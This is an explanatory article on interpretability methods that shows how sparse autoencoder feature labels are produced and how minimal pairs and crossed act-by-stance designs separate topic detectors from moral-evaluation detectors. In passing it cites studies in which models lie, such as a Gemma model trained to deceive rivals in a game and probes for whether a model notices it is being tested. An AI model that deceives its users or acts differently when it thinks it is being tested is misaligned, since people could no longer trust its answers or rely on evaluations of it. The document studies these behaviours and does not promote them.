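# Stimulus designs that separate topic detection from moral evaluation in language model features

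## What a sparse autoencoder feature is and what its label leaves open

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is one of the main tools of interpretability, the study of what happens inside such a model. It splits the model's internal activity into thousands or millions of components called features. Many features have labels, and some of these labels concern ethics, such as "deception" or "harm". A label summarizes examples of text that activate the feature, so a feature labeled "deception" may respond to any text about deception, to the word "lie", or to a verdict that someone has acted wrongly. Stimulus design means writing texts that tell these possibilities apart. The experimenter changes one property of a text, holds the others fixed, and measures whether the feature's response changes.

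### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. It represents each token by a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates each token's vector, partly with information from earlier tokens, so the vector for "bank" comes to carry different information when it follows "river" than when it follows "savings". A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state. The model predicts the next token from the last token's hidden state after the final layer.

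Anthropic explains that the individual neurons (single units) of a language model are hard to interpret because the model represents each concept with many neurons, and each neuron helps to represent many concepts. SAEs rest on two hypotheses about how models represent concepts. The linear representation hypothesis is that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states. The superposition hypothesis is that a model represents more concepts than this space has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to each other. If both hold, each hidden state is roughly a sum of a few directions from a very long list, and an SAE is a way to recover that list.

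### The sparse autoencoder

Researchers train an SAE on a large number of hidden states from one layer of one model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, set out a common form. The first half of the network, the encoder, turns a hidden state $\mathbf{x}$ into a list of activations, one for each feature $i$:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i\right)$$

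The training sets the weights $\mathbf{w}_i$ and the bias $b_i$, and ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the hidden state as a weighted sum of $F$ vectors:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_F + \mathbf{c}$$

The vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the feature, and its activation is the weight it receives at this token. The constant vector $\mathbf{c}$ is the decoder's bias. (Where $\mathbf{d}_i$ does not have length 1, Templeton and colleagues multiply the weight by the length.) The training minimises the average of

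$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

over all the hidden states in the training set. The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises activity, and so pushes most activations to zero; $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

A toy example with three features and two-dimensional hidden states shows the arithmetic. Let the feature vectors be $(1, 0)$ for money, $(0, 1)$ for lying and $(-0.6, -0.8)$ for weather. Let the encoder use the same vectors with a bias of $-0.2$ for each feature, and let the decoder's bias be zero. Suppose the hidden state at "lied" in "the banker lied" is $(1, 3)$. The encoder computes $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$ for money, $3 - 0.2 = 2.8$ for lying, and $-0.6 - 2.4 - 0.2 = -3.2$ for weather, which ReLU sets to zero. The decoder returns $0.8 \cdot (1, 0) + 2.8 \cdot (0, 1) = (0.8, 2.8)$, which is close to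 the original $(1, 3)$. The squared error is $0.08$ and the penalty for activity is $3.6\lambda$.

The full set of features in a trained SAE is called a dictionary. The three dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues held about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the hidden states. The remaining variance, up to 35%, may include distinctions that the model represents but no feature captures. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were "dead", meaning they stayed inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens. Other designs enforce sparsity differently. For instance, a TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest activations at each token.

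Sparse autoencoder training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features. It does not reward matching a human concept, so the features in the finished dictionary have no names.

### How a feature gets its name

Nobody can read tens of thousands of features by hand, so researchers have another language model name most of them. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this method in 2023, using GPT-4 to describe single neurons from the texts that activated them most. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) recounts how Anthropic's researchers then applied similar techniques to SAE features. Researchers run a large body of text through the model, record where the feature is active, and collect the passages with the highest activations, called the top-activating texts. A language model then writes a short description of what these passages have in common.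 In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), GPT-4.1 received 40 passages per feature, each with 32 tokens of context. A language model then scored each description on 50 passages where the feature was active and 50 where it was not. The procedure cost about $50 for 540 features.

A good score means that the description helps to pick out the active passages, but the description may not name the property the feature responds to. A passage about a swindler and a random passage about gardening differ in subject, vocabulary and tone, so a description based on any of these would score well. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a stricter method. It also gives the describing model passages with weaker activations, and its test includes passages where the feature is inactive but one with a similar vector is active. This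 catches descriptions that are too broad, but it separates topic from moral evaluation only if the two features happen to differ in exactly that way.

Labels can also be wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a feature whose existing label was third-person singular verbs. Texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature, which actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and found two features with nearly the same label but different triggers. At layer 18, "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on words such as "espresso" and on their German and Japanese translations, as expected of a feature for the subject. At layer 29, "references to coffee" was active on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When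 the researchers suppressed this second feature, the model continued a sentence about a funeral with words like "casket" instead of "coffin". The difference between the two features can't be inferred from their labels. Ronge and colleagues cite advice from within Anthropic to treat automatic labels as hypotheses, which seems about right.

### One public feature page

The same family of dictionaries, Llama Scope, contains a feature whose label concerns ethics. Neuronpedia, a public website with pages for the features of many open dictionaries, lists it as feature 14895 at layer 13, one of 32,768 in its dictionary. The small OpenAI model gpt-4o-mini labeled it "references to dishonesty and deception in various contexts". The feature is active on 0.051% of tokens, or about one in 2,000. The page also lists the tokens that the feature's vector makes more likely to come next. The top token, "/false",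 fits the label, but the fragments that follow, "inth", "akens" and "ushima", have no visible link to dishonesty.

Three kinds of feature would earn this label. One responds to the subject of deception, and would be active on a neutral encyclopedia entry about forgery. Another responds to certain words, and would be active even on "a deceptively simple recipe", where nobody deceives anybody. A third responds to a judgment, and would be active when a text presents someone's conduct as a breach of trust, whether or not the word "deceive" or a related word occurs.

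In ordinary prose, a topic, the words for it and a moral judgment of it tend to occur together. A newspaper report on a fraudster has fraud as its subject, uses the word "fraud", and leaves little doubt that the man did wrong. A feature's top-activating texts come from ordinary prose, so a summary of them doesn't show which of these properties the feature responds to. A label that begins "references to" is also ambiguous, since a sermon, a dictionary entry and a confession can all refer to dishonesty.

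Collecting more labels does not settle the question. Neuronpedia shows three labels, written by different language models, for a feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B: "instances of deception and misinformation", "Dishonesty, deception, or misrepresentation" and "lying, falsehoods, misrepresentation". All three describe the same theme and leave the question open. Labels for a single feature can also differ in theme. Neuronpedia's page on *oai_token-act-pair*, the labelling method behind feature 14895, lists a feature of the smaller Gemma 2B that gpt-4o-mini labelled as economic agreements or negotiations and gpt-4o labelled as "names of places or locations".

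There is some direct evidence that the doubt also applies to ethics labels. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found in *The Secret Agenda* that features with deception labels were rarely active while a model lied. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) found in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* that the moral features they located mostly track the word "morally".

### Features that cover both a thing and talk about it

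Even a careful label can be ambiguous, because some features are broad. Templeton and colleagues reported this as a main finding in their May 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. One feature was active on code with security vulnerabilities, on abstract discussion of such vulnerabilities, and even on images of people bypassing security measures, although the researchers had trained the SAE on text alone. When they held the feature at five times its observed maximum, the model wrote code with a buffer overflow, a classic security flaw. A more general harm feature was active on texts describing drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. The researchers estimated that it contributed more than any other feature to the word "cannot" in the model's reply to a question about making methamphetamine.

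Templeton and colleagues saw this breadth as a reason for optimism. If one feature covers both discussions and instances of a danger, an SAE trained on texts that discuss the danger may also pick up the danger itself. But the breadth also makes it harder to tell what the feature responds to. Vulnerable code and an essay on vulnerable code share a subject, and both involve something bad, which the essay will usually call bad. A feature that detects the subject would be active on both, and so would a feature that detects badness. Similarly, a feature that is active on a swindle, a legal definition of fraud and a sermon against fraud might track fraud as a topic or fraud as a wrong, and testing it on more passages of the same sort would not show which.

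The labels in the study, most of which Claude wrote, variously describe words, topics and behavior. One is for the word "vulnerability" in the context of security, another reads "Discussion of backdoors in code", and a third reads "People pretending to do things or lying about what they have done". To check the descriptions of four features with simple interpretations, the researchers had Claude 3 Opus rate how well roughly 1,000 activating passages per feature matched, on a scale from 0 to 3. The strongly activating passages matched well. But a passage that condemns a lie could score 3 whether the description named the subject of lying, the word "lie" or the condemnation. Templeton and colleagues also cautioned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different.

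### Minimal pairs, probes and ablation

The same study contains small examples of a sharper test, though for code and not for ethics. One feature was active on the function name "bar" when the program defined "bar" as addition, but inactive when the program defined it as multiplication. The name was the same in both programs, so it cannot explain the difference. Two texts like these, which differ in one controlled respect and otherwise match, form a minimal pair. The researchers also tested alternative readings of a feature for errors in code. It was active on a misspelled variable name in Python and on similar bugs in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It was inactive on misspellings in English prose, which ruled out a feature for typing errors in general. Division by zero also activated it, so it was not limited to misspellings in code.

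A moral minimal pair from Liga and colleagues contrasts comforting a crying child with mocking one. The crying child stays the same, and the conduct changes from kind to cruel. But the edit also replaces a gentle word with a harsh one, and much of the work in stimulus design goes into dealing with side effects like this.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on hidden states to read off a property of the text. In the version that Templeton and colleagues tried, they took the average hidden state on texts with the property and subtracted the average on texts without it:

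$$\mathbf{p} = \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{with}} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{without}}$$

The product $\mathbf{p} \cdot \mathbf{x}$ then scores a new hidden state. An SAE learns its features without labeled examples, whereas a probe depends on the texts its maker chose. If the positive examples are lies and the negative ones are weather reports, the probe may learn to separate them by vocabulary rather than honesty. Probes therefore need well-matched texts as much as SAE features do. Even a successful probe shows only that the information is present in the hidden state, not whether the model uses it.

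Ablation addresses that further point. The experimenter removes a component's contribution, or replaces it by an average, and observes how the output changes. For an SAE feature the simplest form is to set its activation to zero at a token, which turns the hidden state into

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

and to let the remaining layers run on the result. Strong activity is a poor guide to what such a test will find. When Claude 3 Sonnet had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal affected the answer most. Across this prompt and one other, the correlation between activation and the effect of ablation was just 0.12.

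An ethics feature is a feature whose label or selection ties it to morality, harm, fairness or deception. Such a feature may respond to the subject of a text or to the moral evaluation of the conduct in it. Ablation can show that the feature matters for an answer, but not which of the two it responds to. To distinguish them, the experimenter needs texts that keep the subject the same and change the evaluation.

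## Turning rival readings of a feature into predictions

A reading of a feature is a hypothesis about which property of a text makes it active. To test a reading against its rivals, the experimenter looks for a change to a text for which they predict different results. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) applies this procedure to probes for grammatical sentences. The rival reading was that the probes detected how acceptable a sentence sounds in general. If so, they should also respond to things that affect acceptability but not grammar, such as whether the event described is plausible. The researchers found such an effect, then tested whether anything specific to grammar remained.

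Many studies skip this step. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that research on human-like misbehavior in AI often lacks controls that separate the intended phenomenon from simpler explanations. A deception probe, for example, may respond to high-stakes vocabulary, villainous characters, role-play or negative sentiment. To expose such errors, they built test sets containing only honest texts, so any text a probe flags as deceptive is a false positive.

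### Seven readings of an ethics feature

Suppose a feature has the label "misuse of charity funds". At least seven readings are compatible with it:

- A word detector is active on particular words, such as "disgraceful", whatever the sentence does with them.
- A topic detector is active on a subject, here charity money, however people behave in the text.
- A good-or-bad detector is active on anything bad, including bad luck. (Activations can't be negative, so good things would need a feature of their own.)
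- A detector of judged conduct is active when someone falls short by any norm, whether of morality, prudence, manners, taste or evidence.
- A detector of moral wrongness is active only when the conduct is morally wrong, whether or not the text points this out.
- A detector of expressed condemnation is active when the text condemns someone's conduct, deservedly or not.
- A feature that prepares the model's own reply is active when the model is about to write something in particular, such as a refusal.

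Four of these readings can be put in order, and a short series of texts on one subject distinguishes them. None of the texts contains a verdict.

| Text | Topic | Good-or-bad | Judged conduct | Moral wrongness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora took the charity's money without permission. | active | active | active | active |
| Nora wrote up the charity's accounts in ugly handwriting. | active | active | active | inactive |
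| A flood destroyed the charity's money. | active | active | inactive | inactive |
| Nora banked the charity's money as instructed. | active | inactive | inactive | inactive |

Brain-imaging researchers have used a similar graded design. *Abnormal frontostriatal activity in recently abstinent cocaine users during implicit moral processing* used three sets of 25 pictures: unpleasant scenes with a moral violation, such as an attack; unpleasant scenes without one, such as an argument; and neutral scenes. The researchers matched the two unpleasant sets on emotional arousal so that arousal would not explain a difference between them. For language models, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compares moral scenarios with a baseline of scenarios about social norms, using roughly 200 in each category.

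Liga and colleagues set out three readings: moral content, judgment by any norm, and the word "morally". They wrote down their predictions before running any model on the new texts. Their main results concern attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens, and not SAE features. In each of 14 models, they took ten heads that an earlier search had picked out on moral texts and measured these heads' share of the total effect on the model's answer. If the heads track moral wrongness, their share should be larger on moral pairs, which differ by a moral standard, than on other-norm pairs, which differ by prudence, etiquette, taste or evidence. The two shares were equal when the prompt contained "morally" (a ratio of 1.00), and the moral share was slightly smaller when it did not (0.90). Without the word, the heads also carried as large a share on pairs in which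 nobody's conduct is judged but something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a village raffle. The share was about a fifth lower for pairs about things. On this evidence, the "moral" heads are closer to good-or-bad detectors with a leaning towards people.

The word-detector reading is more plausible than people usually assume, partly because of how SAEs work. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied features that researchers would normally select as "reasoning" features. Depending on the model, layer and data, 45% to 90% of them became active when a few associated tokens were present in text without any reasoning. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the many forms reasoning takes, which spread its trace in the hidden states over many directions, while a word such as "wait" contributes along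 the same direction each time. In their simplified model, the penalty for activity shrinks every weight towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and removes any weight smaller than that. Suppose the word contributes a vector of length 2 along one direction, and the reasoning contributes a vector of the same length spread evenly over 100 directions, with $2/\sqrt{100} = 0.2$ along each. If $\lambda/2 = 0.5$, the word keeps a weight of 1.5 and the reasoning disappears. Moral wrongs also take many forms, while verdict words recur unchanged, so ethics features may well have the same bias.

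Unlike the other six readings, reply preparation concerns what the model is about to write. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which reflect the tokens they are active on, from output features, which make particular next tokens more likely. In two of Google's Gemma 2 models, few features were strongly both. Features in the first half of the layers were mostly input features, and output features appeared mainly in the last third. A late-layer feature may therefore be active on a description of a theft because the model is about to write "wrong" or refuse.

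A model can also represent refusal separately from moral judgment. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares the direction for refusing a request with the direction for disapproving of an act in open chat models. In OLMo-3, the cosine between the two was 0.10 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle), which is within the range of up to about 0.41 that chance alone could produce in that part of the model. Removing the refusal direction cut the refusal rate from 0.25 to zero and barely changed the moral judgment score (0.73 against 0.75). To test whether a feature prepares the reply, the experimenter keeps the passage about the theft and changes the request that follows it from help with a similar theft to a translation into French. With this change, a feature that prepares a refusal should become inactive at the last token of the prompt.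 If the feature responds to the passage itself, there is no reason to expect its activation to differ between the two requests.

### Why varying the stance is not enough

Stance, meaning whether a text condemns, endorses or neutrally reports an act, seems the obvious thing to vary. The experimenter writes two versions of a text about the same theft, one condemning it and one praising it, and compares the feature's activations. Equal activations may seem to show that the feature tracks the topic, since its activation does not change with the evaluation.

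Taking the charity's money is just as wrong when a writer praises it as when a writer condemns it, so a detector of moral wrongness would respond equally to both versions. A topic detector would too, so finding no change can't favor either reading. Adding a thousand more thefts would not help, because the two readings make the same prediction for every one. The comparison does test whether the feature detects expressed condemnation, since that reading predicts a fall in activation when the writer praises the theft. To separate topic from wrongness, the design also needs an innocent act on the same subject.

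*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this situation perfect aliasing. Two labels agree on every example, so the examples cannot show which one a probe has learned. The study concerns truth probes, but the logic applies directly to ethics features. Its models played a game in which they were supposed to report a secret bit (0 or 1) truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the required answer are always the same. Jayabahu trained a probe on these conversations alone and tested it on conversations with rivals. For a version of Gemma 2 9B that always lied to rivals, the probe scored 0.006, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking, so it ranked the rival conversations almost exactly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. The true bit was therefore clearly still readable, although the first score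 alone might have suggested that the model had hidden or lost it. The second probe also had about twice as many examples, so separating the labels may not explain the whole improvement.

The opposite shortcut is to compare a condemned theft with a praised deposit. Ordinary prose offers roughly this comparison, because its verdicts usually fit the acts. A feature that tracks topic should respond equally to both, while one that tracks wrongness should respond less to the deposit. But a feature that tracks expressed condemnation should also respond less to the deposit, so the comparison can't distinguish it from one that tracks wrongness. Crossing the factors, by using every combination of act and stance, solves both problems.

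### A worked example: act by stance

The following four texts cross two acts with two stances:

- Wrongful, condemned: "Nora took the charity's money without permission, and that was disgraceful."
- Wrongful, endorsed: "Nora took the charity's money without permission, and that was admirable."
- Innocent, condemned: "Nora banked the charity's money as instructed, and that was disgraceful."
- Innocent, endorsed: "Nora banked the charity's money as instructed, and that was admirable."

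The experimenter reads the activation at the final token. The verdict comes after "permission", so the stance cannot affect the hidden state at that word.

Three numbers summarize the results. Write $y_{WC}$ for the activation on the wrongful, condemned text, $y_{IE}$ for the innocent, endorsed one, and so on. The main effect of a factor is the average activation at one of its levels minus the average at the other:

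$$\text{act} = \frac{y_{WC}+y_{WE}}{2} - \frac{y_{IC}+y_{IE}}{2} \qquad\quad \text{stance} = \frac{y_{WC}+y_{IC}}{2} - \frac{y_{WE}+y_{IE}}{2}$$

The interaction measures whether the effect of stance depends on the act. Under the convention in *Factorial Designs at Two Levels*, a textbook chapter on such experiments, it is half the difference between the two effects of stance:

$$\text{interaction} = \frac{1}{2}\Big[(y_{WC}-y_{WE}) - (y_{IC}-y_{IE})\Big]$$

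The table applies these formulas to four idealized features. All the activations are invented.

| Feature responds to | Wrongful, condemned | Wrongful, endorsed | Innocent, condemned | Innocent, endorsed | Act | Stance | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moral wrongness | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Expressed condemnation | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
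| Endorsement of wrongdoing | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 | −4 |

The wrongful columns alone reproduce the problem described above, since the topic and wrongness readings both predict 8 in each. Their predictions differ only in the innocent columns. For endorsement of wrongdoing, the main effect of act is $(0+8)/2 - (0+0)/2 = 4$, the main effect of stance is $(0+0)/2 - (8+0)/2 = -4$, and the interaction is $\frac{1}{2}[(0-8)-(0-0)] = -4$. Someone who saw only the main effect of act might mistake this feature for a weak detector of wrongness, although it does not respond to condemned theft.

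Main effects can also miss a pattern completely. Two of the texts give a verdict that doesn't fit the act, one by condemning an innocent act and the other by praising theft. A feature that responds to this mismatch would have activations of 0, 8, 8 and 0. Both of its main effects are zero, as for a topic detector, but its interaction is −8. Reports should therefore always show the four activations next to the summary numbers.

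Some interactions come from the SAE's ReLU. Suppose the encoder adds 4 for a wrongful act and 4 for condemnation, and has a bias of −4. Before ReLU, texts with both, only the act, only condemnation and neither receive 4, 0, 0 and −4, so the interaction is zero. ReLU replaces the −4 with 0, which raises the interaction to 2. The feature then appears to respond specifically to condemned wrongdoing, although the encoder only adds the two contributions and ReLU applies a threshold. Recording the encoder's value before ReLU reveals this.

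Two rows in the table are also less conclusive than they look. A feature that is active on every English sentence would also produce 8, 8, 8, 8, so the topic reading needs a comparison text on an unrelated subject, such as watering a garden. The pattern 8, 8, 0, 0 fits a detector of theft as well as a detector of wrongness, because both acts concern charity money but only one is a theft, and theft is itself a narrower topic. The pattern would also fit a detector of the phrase "without permission".

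Brain-imaging research offers a remedy for the theft problem. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* describes cognitive subtraction, which compares two tasks that share their inputs and outputs and differ in the mental process between them. The comparison of theft with banking attempts something similar. The same primer also describes overlap designs, which use tasks with different inputs and outputs that share a process. The counterpart here is a set of wrongs with nothing else in common, such as mocking a child, forging a signature and abandoning a dog, each with an innocent act on its own subject. A theft detector is silent on most of these, while a wrongness detector is active on all the wrongful ones. (The section on changing the moral verdict shows how researchers have written such pairs.)

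### How a word detector passes for a condemnation detector

In the four texts about Nora, both condemning versions contain "disgraceful" and neither endorsing version does. A detector of that word therefore gives the same values, 8, 0, 8, 0, as a detector of expressed condemnation. The two are again perfectly aliased, and crossing act with stance doesn't prevent this because the word appears with the same stance for both acts.

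Two more texts distinguish the two readings. One condemns without using the word "disgraceful": "Nora took the charity's money without permission, and she should be ashamed of herself." The other uses the word but does not condemn: "Nora took the charity's money without permission, and there was nothing disgraceful in that." A condemnation detector would read 8 on the first and 0 on the second, while a word detector would read 0 and 8. A later section discusses a further test, which removes the cue words altogether.

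Content moderation has long faced this confusion. Counterspeech often quotes a hateful phrase to object to it, so it contains the offending words but takes the opposite stance. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) recounts that earlier work on toxic comment classifiers listed such quotations as a source of false alarms.

Even a feature that passes this test might respond to negative tone rather than condemnation. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), a survey, points out that stance is always towards some target and can differ from tone. Its example, "The policy is harsh but necessary", sounds negative but supports the policy. A text that calls Nora's act "ruthless but right" could separate these two readings. A detector of negative tone should respond to "ruthless", while a condemnation detector should stay inactive.

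### Adding speaker, genre and outcome

The last three factors the experimenter might vary are the speaker (a colleague or Nora herself), the genre (a news report or a short story), and the outcome (canceled meals for the charity's clients or no loss to anyone). The table starts from a text in which a wrongful act is condemned and shows what each reading predicts when only one factor changes.

| Reading | Taking → banking | Condemned → endorsed | Colleague → Nora | News → story | Meals canceled → no loss |
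|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word ("disgraceful") | same | falls | same | same | same |
| Topic (charity money) | same | same | same | same | same |
| Good-or-bad | falls | may fall | same | same | falls |
| Judged conduct, any norm | falls | same | same | same | same |
| Moral wrongness | falls | same | same | same | same or falls |
| Expressed condemnation | same | falls | same | same | same |
| Reply preparation | may change | may change | may change | may change | may change |

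Where two rows have the same entries, the design cannot yet tell those readings apart. Judged conduct and moral wrongness differ only in the outcome column, and only on one view of wrongness, so separating them reliably requires the text about ugly handwriting. Reply preparation could produce almost any pattern, because each of these edits can change what the model would say next. Only the change of request isolates reply preparation.

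The entry "same or falls" reflects a disagreement in ethics. If taking money without permission is wrong in itself, the outcome doesn't affect whether the act was wrong, but if the wrong lies in the harm, the act is less wrong when nobody loses anything. The experimenter has to choose one of these views before looking at the activations, because otherwise either result would count as a success.

Speaker and genre are varied to catch readings that are not on the list. Six of the seven listed readings predict no change when either one varies. If the activation disappears when the news report becomes a short story, the feature may respond to crime reporting, and none of those six readings is right as it stands.

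### Which combinations to keep

A design with $k$ factors at two levels each has $2^k$ combinations. Act and stance alone give 4, and all five factors give 32. With a neutral stance, a third genre and a third speaker, the number rises to $2 \cdot 3 \cdot 3 \cdot 3 \cdot 2 = 108$. Forty scenarios would then require 4,320 texts. Running them through a model takes little compute, but somebody has to write each one and check that it makes sense.

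A smaller set of texts provides most of the useful comparisons. It needs all four combinations of act and stance. For each of speaker, genre and outcome, adding a theft and a deposit at the new level, both condemned, is usually enough, which brings the total to ten. Including both acts shows whether the feature still responds to them differently after the change. For the outcome, something other than Nora has to cause the loss in the innocent version, such as a bank failure. If the first four texts suggest that the feature follows condemnation, the six added texts should instead vary the stance and hold the act fixed. Five more texts cover ugly handwriting, the flood, the garden, condemnation without "disgraceful" and "disgraceful" without condemnation. The resulting 15 texts per scenario test distinctions that the full set of 32 would miss, but they cannot measure most of the interactions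 among speaker, genre and outcome.

Choosing combinations merely for balance is riskier. Suppose an experimenter adds the speaker to act and stance but keeps only four of the eight combinations. A colleague writes the condemned theft and the endorsed deposit, and Nora writes the endorsed theft and the condemned deposit. The design is balanced because each level of each factor occurs twice. The feature for endorsement of wrongdoing ignores the speaker, and its activation is 8 on the endorsed theft and 0 elsewhere. It therefore averages 4 on Nora's texts and 0 on the colleague's, and the experimenter would mistake the interaction between act and stance for an effect of the speaker. Including the other four combinations could have separated the two.

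Each factor level also needs several wordings. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied probes for whether a model registers that it is being tested, a different concept but a similar design. Noël wrote six ways to present a prompt as a test and six ways to present it as ordinary use, crossed them, and wrapped identical task text in each pair. With one test wording held fixed, changing only the ordinary-use wording moved the correlation between probe score and model size across four models from +0.94 to −0.82. An index of how reliably the scores compare models, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.018 for a single pair of wordings. Unlimited extra test items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited extra wordings would raise it to 0.541. If ethics features behave at all similarly, ten scenarios with four condemning wordings each are a better use of effort than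 forty scenarios that all end in "disgraceful".

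## Writing pairs that change the moral verdict and keep the topic

The sentences about Nora's theft and Nora's deposit differ in several words, and smaller edits leave fewer alternative explanations for a difference in the model's response. Liga and colleagues wrote 282 pairs whose two versions differ by one to three tokens, asked people to rate most of them, and ran them on 14 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Their method of writing pairs can also be used to study SAE features, but their main results concern attention heads and don't carry over.

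### How the pairs are built

Each pair consists of a better and a worse version of a short phrase. In a moral pair, the versions differ in harm, fairness, honesty, consent, property or loyalty. In an other-norm pair, one version is worse by a standard that is not specifically moral. In a descriptive pair, one thing or situation is better than the other, and nobody's conduct is being judged.

| Kind | Phrase | Better → worse |
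|---|---|---|
| Moral | … a crying child at the playground | Comforting → Mocking |
| Other-norm: prudence | … the tent before the first camping trip | Inspecting → Forgetting |
| Other-norm: etiquette | … the host when you arrive at a party | Greeting → Avoiding |
| Other-norm: taste | … the hedges in front of a historic mansion | Trimming → Hacking |
| Other-norm: evidence | … a surprising statistic before citing it | Verifying → Trusting |
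| Descriptive | The harvest after a season of … | steady rain → severe drought |

The moral and other-norm pairs use the same four sentence templates, in which the edit changes the first verb, a function word, an object or modifier, or the reason at the end of the phrase. Each template makes up 19% to 31% of each group, so a component that responds to opening verbs is exposed to them about equally often in both. No phrase contains a word that later counts as an answer, such as "good" or "wrong", and no two pairs share half of their content words.

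The two versions of a pair also have the same number of tokens in all three tokenizers that the models use. Matching the lengths avoids a problem in an earlier set of 73 moral pairs from the same project, where 26 or 27 pairs, depending on the tokenizer, had versions of different lengths. The experiments copied activity from one version into the other, token by token, so in those pairs everything after the edit was copied to the wrong position. When the worse version was longer, its last token, where the model gives its answer, received no copied activity. The results seemed to reveal two types of pathway through the models, but in all 665 cases the type depended only on whether the worse version had more tokens.

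Unequal lengths matter less when researchers read a feature's activation only at the last token. But if the wrongful version is usually longer, the feature might be tracking length.

Every phrase then goes into a frame of fixed text. The two main frames begin with the same two example sentences, one calling a sunny day at the beach good and one calling a flat tire bad. The phrase follows, and the prompt ends in either "is morally" or just "is". The frames include examples because models rarely continue a bare "is" with a verdict. With the earlier pairs in Llama 3.2 1B, adding the examples raised the probability of an evaluative next word from 2–16% to 31–63%.

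The answer score $S$ is the total probability of 14 positive words, such as "acceptable" and "right", minus that of 14 negative ones, such as "bad" and "wrong". The gap of a pair is

$$\text{gap} = S(\text{better}) - S(\text{worse})$$

Suppose a model gives the positive words 0.55 and the negative words 0.10 after the comforting version, and 0.15 and 0.50 after the mocking version (invented numbers). The scores are 0.45 and −0.35, and the gap is 0.80. The researchers analysed a pair in a given model and frame only if its gap was at least 0.02, because a component can't carry a preference that the model doesn't have.

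### Why the other-norm pairs are needed

Replacing "comforting" with "mocking" changes both the moral verdict and whether the conduct meets a standard. The tent pair changes only the second, because forgetting to inspect your own tent is foolish but wrongs nobody.

Most earlier work lacked this control. Liga and colleagues discuss seven studies that looked for moral components inside language models. Most called a component moral because it responded differently to moral text than to immoral or neutral text, or because changing it changed the model's answer to a moral question. Only one study compared moral content with another kind of norm.

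The group's first search shows how much a weak control can mislead. It compared the 73 earlier moral pairs, which all ended in "is morally", with 32 descriptive pairs on subjects such as the weather in Paris in summer and in winter. The weather pairs ended in phrases such as "is typically" and had different answer words, such as "warm" and "chilly". In Llama 3.2 1B, 442 of the 512 heads (86%) had a significantly larger effect on the moral pairs, a result that would make them all moral heads if taken at face value.

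A pilot then replaced the weather pairs with 81 other-norm pairs that used the same "is morally" frame and answer words as the moral pairs. Averaged over all heads, the effect on the moral pairs was 2.25 times the effect on the weather pairs, but only 1.03 times the effect on the other-norm pairs. So almost none of the original difference came from moral content. It came from the frame, the answer words or the weather pairs' lack of conduct to judge. The pilot doesn't show which, because all three changed at once.

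Other-norm pairs can be a poor control if their form differs from that of the moral pairs. The group had added 189 other-norm pairs for its search for SAE features, and these mostly contrasted whole sentences. In 81% of them, the two versions began with different words. The average edit covered 7.7 tokens, compared with 4.2 in the moral pairs. Larger edits tend to change features more, whatever the text is about. For the new set, the researchers drew a random sample of other-norm pairs 5,000 times and kept the sample that best matched the moral pairs in length and in the size and position of the edit.

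### Checking the pairs with people

Readers may disagree with a writer about whether a pair is moral. For example, hacking at a mansion's hedges could strike someone as vandalism. Liga and colleagues therefore gave 242 of the 282 candidate pairs to five annotators, all fluent in English. Of the 242 pairs, 89 were meant as moral, 113 as other-norm and 40 as descriptive. The annotators did not know which category a pair belonged to, that the pairs formed groups, or what the study expected to find. The researchers asked them to work alone and without an AI assistant.

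For each pair, the annotators answered these questions:

- Which version is better, or is there no clear difference?
- How much worse is the other version, from 1 (a little) to 3 (very much)?
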